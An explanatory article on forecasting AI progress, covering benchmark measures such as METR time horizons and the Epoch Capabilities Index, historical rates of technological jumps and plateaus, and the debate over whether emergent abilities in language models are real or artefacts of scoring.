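# Near-term and long-run forecasts of AI progress and its effects on society

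## What counts as steady progress, a plateau or a jump?

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do at some future date and of what their use will change. A recurring question is whether AI systems improve at an even rate or alternate between long flat stretches and sudden rises. Another is how far ahead a forecast reaches, because forecasts for the next few years and for the coming decades rest on different evidence and go wrong in different ways, even when they use the same words.

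A near-term forecast looks five years ahead or less, and a long-run forecast ten years or more. For dates in between, it is safest to name the year. How far ahead a forecast looks matters because disagreements about a growth rate compound. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tracks the "50% time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks a system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length had doubled every seven months since 2019, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and possibly every four months in 2024. After two years, the faster rate gives a horizon about six times as long as the slower one. After ten years, the ratio is about 7,400. A two-year forecast that uses the wrong rate is therefore off by a factor of about six, but a ten-year forecast depends on assumptions that no present measurement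 can settle.

### Capability, diffusion and effect

Forecasts often confuse capability, diffusion and social effect. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. Diffusion is the spread of its use among people, firms and institutions. Social effect is what that use changes, such as wages, output or how people learn.

Practical use can lag years behind gains in measured capability. The Second Thoughts newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of language models, which by 2018 exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) but were still useless for most tasks. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, observed that adoption was only then picking up pace, almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also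 argued that adoption could continue through a plateau in capability, and that the next generation of systems would then spread much faster because firms would already have the software and habits in place.

Gains in capability also do not carry over to the other layers at a fixed rate. One of the time-horizon work's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a system needs half as many human interventions, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more labour.

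### Levels, slopes and axes

Suppose an index of capability has risen by 10 points a year for several years, and a new system scores 25 points above that trend. This is a jump equal to two and a half years of earlier progress. If later systems again gain 10 points a year, the new trend line is higher than the old one but parallel to it. If they keep gaining 20 points a year, progress has accelerated. If they gain little or nothing, the index has reached a plateau.

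An observer cannot tell from a single release which of these is under way, and even a run of releases can mislead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a test for acceleration and tried it on simulated data. When the simulated rate of progress doubled, the test usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A jump and an acceleration can also happen together. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), both happened with the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

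The choice of vertical axis also affects whether growth looks like steady progress or a late surge. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On an ordinary axis, half of that height is added in the final year, so the graph looks nearly flat for a long time and then shoots up. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor, the same numbers make a straight line.

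The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two models from the company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update added more than all the AI research before it. Measured in doublings, it added about 1.3, compared with roughly 13 between the language model GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-2's horizon at two seconds. Few people would call Opus 4.6 a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That is a fair reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, but it does not prove that each doubling adds the same amount of ability.

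Stating the size of a jump in years avoids part of the difficulty. The size then depends on when the old trend would have reached the new level, and changing the scale of the axis does not change that date. But the forecaster still has to choose which curve to extend. Assuming growth by a fixed number of minutes each year gives a very different date from assuming doubling at a fixed rate.

### How a test turns ability into a score

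Benchmark scores add a distortion of their own, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The usual way to describe it is a logistic formula:

p = 1/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here p is the expected score, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The table gives the scores for five models, with abilities spaced two units apart, on tasks with three different values of a.

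| θ - b | Score if a = 0.5 | Score if a = 1 | Score if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 12% | 2% | 0.03% |
| -2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

In the middle column, each model is better than the last by the same amount, yet the scores rise by 10 points, then 38, 38 and 10. A plot of these scores over time would show a plateau, a jump and another plateau, entirely because of the test. The effect is stronger with a = 2, where nearly the whole rise happens in two steps. Giving credit only for wholly correct answers can make the jump even sharper.

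How sharply a benchmark's scores respond to gains in ability depends partly on how it was built. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off. Scores on a thousand questions of similar difficulty change a lot with small gains in ability, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the same thousand questions over many levels of difficulty widens the range, but the results get noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. Long histories of progress therefore need some way of joining one test to the next.

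### Two longer yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model to combine results from many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues gave each model a number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for sharpness, and assumed that scores follow the logistic formula above. They then fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had been tested on every benchmark, but many benchmarks were shared between models. If an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark allows the two models to be compared. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

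Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on that scale should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay on the missing y-axis disputes this because the equal spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve of the same shape, and other curves fit the data about as well. Its author concedes that the broad picture would hold with a different curve. A more serious worry in the same essay is that people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. If new tests happen to be sharper, or favour whatever the newest models are good at, a constant rate of improvement can look like an acceleration. This objection weakens claims about a change of slope, but not the ranking of models or the large gains over several years.

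METR's time horizon takes its difficulty scale from outside AI altogether, from the clock. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, and a person needs about three seconds for it; one of the longest asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies, at about eight hours. The team paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and had each AI system attempt each task about eight times. They then fitted the logistic formula with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty:

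p = 1/(1 + e^(-β(log h - log t)))

In this version, t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In the original study, horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter, so a two-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work unattended, and systems usually finish much faster than people do.

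Equal gains in time horizon on a logarithmic axis are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, and a model that crosses the flat region will seem to jump.

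Wide error bars also make it hard to call a single release a jump. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the horizon from just under 12 hours to a little over 7. The slope across many models is more reliable than any single estimate, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

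Both measures leave out much of what people do at work. The ECI combines benchmarks that lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism, and it reduces a model's strengths and weaknesses to one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks behind the time horizon are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Nobody interrupts the system or changes the goal halfway through, and there is no colleague to persuade. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Context also makes a large difference. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, and METR's horizons describe work done with little prior context,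 like the contractors'.

Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on the messier half of their tasks but improved there at a similar rate. This suggests that what the tasks leave out lowers performance more than it changes the rate of improvement. The finding offers only limited support for the trend, because even the messier half was fairly tidy.

### A steep rise on one benchmark

ARC-AGI-2 shows how these problems combine. In each puzzle, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers kept to the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next version.

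In May 2025 the best AI systems scored about 3% on ARC Prize's benchmark. Late that year, ARC Prize (2025) reported 24% for the winner of its open competition, 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an added procedure for refining its answers. By February 2026 the top score was about 85%. Measured by score, this is clearly a jump.

Progress looks steadier when the logistic formula is used to convert scores into ability. With a = 1, a score of 3% puts ability 3.5 units below the difficulty of the test, 54% puts it 0.2 above, and 85% puts it 1.7 above. Ability therefore rose about 3.6 units in the first seven months or so and 1.6 in the next two to three, a roughly even pace or a modest quickening. But if the late-2025 point is Opus 4.5, chosen because it is a model without the added refinement procedure, the gains are 3.0 and 2.2 units and the pace about doubles.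 Another value of a would scale every gain equally, so these comparisons would still hold. The starting point is also uncertain, because scores that low rest on a handful of solved puzzles. If the true success rate in May 2025 was 1%, the first gain would be about one unit larger.

There are also reasons to doubt that the series tracks general ability. The designers chose puzzles that AI systems failed, so the first scores were bound to be near zero. Prize money then drew 1,455 teams to this one test in 2025. Second Thoughts pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of software tasks that take people about 50 minutes, yet it failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that a person can often solve in a few minutes. Part of the later rise therefore came from AI systems catching up in an area where they had been unusually weak.

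Progress also continued elsewhere during the plateau on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on that benchmark stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). During those years, the time horizon on software tasks grew about 120-fold, from two seconds with GPT-2 to about four minutes with GPT-4.

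## How often have other technologies jumped or stalled?

The main measures of AI progress go back only a few years. Records for ships, bridges and explosives cover centuries, so they are better evidence of how often progress jumps or stalls.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is the main attempt to count sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, produced it and last revised it substantially in 2020. The team collected suggested examples of sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and chose a measure for each, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

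Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer jumps large. The team called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it.

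The 21 case studies covered 38 trends, because some technologies had more than one measure. The team found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of which were a hundred years or more. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because a single event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
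| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
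| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not cause large jumps in the outcomes they affected. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths ten or more years ahead of trend, because an earlier drug already worked fairly well. Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend for gins, though the data are poor, and American cotton production grew just as fast before it as after.

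### How the jumps came about

Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. That year Alcock and Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the best liner.

The Atlantic speed record jumped when aeroplanes gained enough range to make the crossing, not because they had suddenly become fast. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) pointed out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record-breaking liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years aircraft gained speed faster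 than ships did without affecting the record, and once one could fly far enough, the record reflected all of those gains at once.

Ballistic missiles are a more extreme case. They coast without power for most of their flight, so a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series, from 1945, reached 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the record for crossing speed by a huge margin. People could have predicted this jump from rocket speeds, as Grace noted, but not from the record for crossings alone.

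Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace listed several features that might explain the jump. Nuclear fission was a recently discovered physical effect, and it releases far more energy from a given mass than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Building such a weapon was worth a huge effort as soon as physicists understood it was possible, so there was no long period of small attempts. There was also a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each of these features mattered.

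The size of this jump depends heavily on the curve used to extrapolate earlier progress. Going from 0.5 to 2 took a thousand years and is two doublings. Going from 2 to 4,500 is about eleven more, which would take some 5,600 years at the same pace, the same order of magnitude as AI Impacts' estimate of 7,000. A straight line through the same figures would put the jump at about three million years. The jump is enormous on either curve, so the choice between them doesn't change the conclusion.

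For the *Great Eastern* it does. This ship, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed and which appeared in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds and used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Against a linear or exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was some 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola:

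size = C/(T - t)

Here t is the current year, T is a fixed future date and C is a constant. The size doubles each time the number of years left until T halves, so the curve approaches infinity at T, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of this curve, and the jumps in the warship series disappear when measured against it.

The small figure offers limited reassurance, because the hyperbola predicts ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, so no ship built in 1858 could have been much more than a decade ahead of it. The curve also stopped fitting soon afterwards. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. A forecaster in 1858 who trusted the hyperbola would have considered the ship nearly normal and then badly overestimated the size of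 later ships.

### Where jumps are common

Whether a technology appears to have jumped depends as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of curve. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so at that rate a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosive power cheaper.

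Across the whole collection, Grace found that the 16 trends tracking a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 had 0.7. One likely reason is that people can push a single feature a long way if they give up enough of everything else. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. But it had a small payload, needed frequent barrel replacements and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The difference could also come partly from how the cases were selected, since single features are easier to measure, which makes their jumps easier to notice.

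Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Until the mid-1980s the record for that temperature had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. A new family of ceramics raised the record from around 30 to over 90 kelvin in 1987 and to about 125 by 1988. Over the period that began with the jump, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

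A growth rate can also change with little or no jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, although the first rise was not unusual for such noisy data. Grace described the link between jumps and changes in growth rate as a quick observation that needs checking.

### How long progress stops

The superconductor record then did not improve for 27 years. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) includes it among 11 data series, some from the earlier investigation and some from a 1981 book on technological innovation. Jeffrey Heninger counted 23 periods of progress in these series, lasting 5 to 78 years with an average of 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years with an average of 21. Progress was stopped or slow for nearly as much of the time as it was under way.

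Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, doubling it about every six months. That is slightly faster than the seven-month doubling METR measured for AI time horizons. From 1976, progress stopped for 19 years. Light intensity and AI time horizons have little in common, but the laser case shows that steep exponential growth can stop abruptly for many years, even after continuing for more than a decade.

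Heninger proposed several reasons why progress in a technology stalls. Some technologies reach a physical limit, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine. Others stall because engineers have refined a basic design until little is left to gain, and progress resumes only when somebody introduces a different design. The system around a technology can also limit its scale. Falling fuel prices can remove the reason to build a more efficient tractor, and wars and regulation can move research effort elsewhere. When prices, wars or regulation cause the stall, the technology could have gone on improving, so the stall is hard to foresee from technical data alone.

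Heninger identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, and another reader might mark different ones. In two of the 18, particle accelerators were still improving, but slowly. Series of records also exaggerate stalls, because a record stays flat between successes even if ordinary machines are improving. On the other hand, at least three of the plateaus were still continuing when the data ended, so their full lengths are longer than the lengths used in the average. One of these is the record for how high people have flown, which had stood for 53 years. Because the page collects examples of progress stopping, it cannot show what share of all technologies stall.

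Progress in one technology can stall while progress across the wider field continues. In optical fibre, the product of bandwidth and distance stopped improving for five years from 1985. Across all telecommunications technologies, the same measure improved smoothly from 1840 to 2015 because new technologies kept replacing old ones.

### The dispute over the base rate

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them (32%). The team picked trends in which someone already expected a jump, so this share is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its counts a loose upper bound. Even within these trends, large, robust jumps came at an average rate of about 0.1% a year.

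Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted a figure without this bias. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he had looked for jumps and found four in the time needed to travel round the world. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had plausibly had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, equivalent to 24% of the technologies. Assuming that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, he estimated 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

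To get a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology except printing had taken to make its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, so a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. Multiplying this by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, and admitted that he had no principled method for doing so.

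In a comment on Sempere's post, a member of AI Impacts said that the two percentages describe different steps of the same search. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of strong candidates in which measurement confirmed a large and robust jump. Multiplying 24% by 32% gives about 8%, close to Sempere's own figure. The two projects had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three of them. That is consistent with 32%, but eight technologies are far too few to test it.

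One objection in the same reply was that Sempere's list mixed broad fields, such as robotics, with single technologies, such as condoms. A field contains many technologies, and a jump in any of them could count as a jump for the whole field, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. The two groups differed only in their rate of medium-sized jumps.

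In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace distinguished the chance that a technology jumps at some time in its history from the chance that it jumps at a particular level of progress, which she thought much lower. Sempere's estimate of 10% over a technology's whole history similarly falls to about 1% for any given decade, and his 30% for AI falls to about 5%. Someone who expects a large jump in AI just as it reaches human ability needs a reason specific to that moment, because the history of other technologies does not supply one.

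All of these estimates depend on subjective judgements. Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many, while AI Impacts may have missed real ones for lack of early data. Another commenter on his post doubted that the exercise was useful, since enough digging in archives can make almost anything look gradual. He suggested that the growth of large ships did not look gradual to the Aztecs. This is a fair warning that social effects can be sudden for people who were not following a technology, but it does not undermine the use of these counts to forecast capability.

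### AI's own record

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The first was the share of images that programs labelled wrongly in the ImageNet contest, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012. By Grace's account, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend. But the earlier trend had only two years of results, too few to say with any confidence where image recognition would have been a decade later. The record is much better for the second trend, the ratings of the best chess programs. They rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out.

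Sempere put his estimate for AI above the general rate partly because he thought GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. Other commenters disagreed because its prediction error had fallen about as far as the trend from smaller models implied. One of them also considered a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would have cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. But computation for AI was growing so fast that this difference equaled slightly under four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

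AI Impacts' historical counts include only jumps of at least ten years of progress, which is a sensible minimum for bridges but very coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. If a time horizon doubles every seven months, a jump of four years multiplies it by more than a hundred. Such a jump would make a near-term forecast badly wrong, but AI Impacts' method would not record it. The low base rate is therefore evidence against jumps worth decades of AI progress, but only weak evidence about jumps of two or three years.

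AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also treats separately the jump that every technology makes when it first appears. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Any measure that starts at zero must at some point rise above zero, and that first increase equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts separates these jumps because they are so common, whereas jumps in an existing trend seem to be rare. In the AXRP interview, Grace said that some of the arguments for unusually sudden progress in AI did not seem good to her, and that others might be good if someone found more support for them.

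Predicting a stall takes less justification than predicting a jump, since plateaus of ten or twenty years are common in long records of a single measure. For AI as a whole, the telecommunications case may be the better guide, because researchers can move to a new method when an old one stops producing gains. If AI does jump, the older cases give some reason to expect a new rate of growth afterwards, so a forecaster who raises the old trend line but keeps its slope may predict too little progress. In the superconductor record, though, the new pace lasted about a year before the 27-year halt.

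## Why can one ability appear suddenly while average progress is smooth?

The historical records of ships, bridges and superconductors each track one quantity. A language model has many abilities, and its average performance can improve smoothly while a single ability seems to appear suddenly. A forecaster who can extrapolate the average may therefore still be unable to predict when the skill they care about will appear.

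### Scaling laws

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and one of 90% gives 0.11. A scaling law relates the average loss to the resources that went into training:

L(N) ∝ N^(-α)

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and α is a measured constant. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computation. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size. At that value, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 17%. The largest of the seven models they tested did not fit the curve, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted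 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

The debate began with a paper by Wei and colleagues that focused on tasks that did not follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, and then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

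"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a forecast that went wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change of design, so the flat results were not a limit of the method.

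### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score answers creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of each other, its score is roughly

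accuracy ≈ p^L

The table applies this to an answer of 20 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a wholly correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The first improvement, from four mistakes to two, is as clear as any later one when we count wrong tokens, but it barely shows when we score whole answers, and on a small test it may not show at all. On a test of 50 questions, the weakest model in the table would score zero more than half the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which the three researchers acknowledged is not true of real answers, but it still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

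They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the team rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, the team found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match and the other only for ranking the right option first. The team also produced a jump deliberately, by training small networks to reconstruct images. The networks' error fell smoothly with size, but when the team counted only the images below a chosen error, an "ability" to reconstruct images suddenly appeared.

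This is strong evidence that some famous jumps came from how the tests were scored. The paper does not support the claim that AGI is foreseeable, which appeared in a heading of a summary from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Schaeffer and colleagues stated that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument covered only some of the earlier claims.

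Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice. A program that fails because of one wrong character is useless to someone who cannot fix it, so for that person the jump is real even if the model's error rate fell gradually.

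Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams, the 57-subject MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, stayed flat until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The turning point was the same whether performance was measured by accuracy, by the probability given to the right option, or by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, among other measures, to make jumps disappear.

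### Identical training runs with different results

Researchers who study scaling usually train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained up to 250 models per size. Models of the same size had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data.

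On two of the tasks, the models were tested on longer problems than they had trained on. Models trained to count over sequences of up to 30 items were tested on sequences of 60, and models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40. At many model sizes, the training runs formed two clusters, one that could solve the longer problems and one that mostly could not, with few runs in between. As the models grew, the share of successful addition runs mostly rose gradually. But for a single random seed, performance could either improve steadily or jump suddenly as model size increased.

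Suppose that four successive model sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of acquiring a skill. The average over many training runs rises steadily with size, but a developer who trains one model of each size sees only whether each model acquired the skill. The most likely result, with a 34% chance, is that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. The apparent threshold would be one size higher in 23% of cases and one size lower in 15%. In about a quarter of cases, a larger model would lack the skill even though a smaller one had it.

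Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their scoring had created the two clusters. For addition, they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two clusters. Runs also split this way on two other tasks. When turning English statements into questions, most six-layer models followed the correct grammatical rule every time, and some followed a wrong rule every time. For MMLU, the team scrambled part of the top layers of a small Qwen2.5 model and retrained it 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into two clusters, and above 20% they all reached at least about the level of guessing.

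Random chance explains only part of these sudden jumps. In the addition task, no model succeeded below a minimum size, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues therefore allowed that there may be a real threshold, well below the size at which most runs succeed. Researchers who test a single series of models can easily miss this threshold and estimate it too high.

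Their MMLU result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem. The runs that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned that format. Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so nobody knows how much luck affects what the biggest models can do. There is some reason to think it matters, because the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about a ten-billionth had as much effect as choosing new random values for all of them.

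### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a skill appears during training, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task the model sees a sequence ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without its last item, and has to supply the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it. All the models with 160 million parameters or more did, but at different points in training, and the larger ones learned earlier on average. The probability they gave to the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. This probability is a continuous measure on a single token, so all-or-nothing scoring of a long answer cannot have caused the jump.

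Baherwani and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention heads, the parts of the model that set how much weight each earlier token has in the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, their attention was sparse, with nearly all the weight on a few tokens. One head focused on the preceding token and another on the item to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the team took the last saved copy of the model that still failed the task. They replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next saved copy and changed nothing else. This closed most of the gap between the two copies, so the older one could now do the task. The method also worked on three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. The skill did not appear very early in training, and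 for most of training the copies were only 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000. The test shows what the older model was missing, but it requires a later model that already has the skill, so it cannot be used to forecast.

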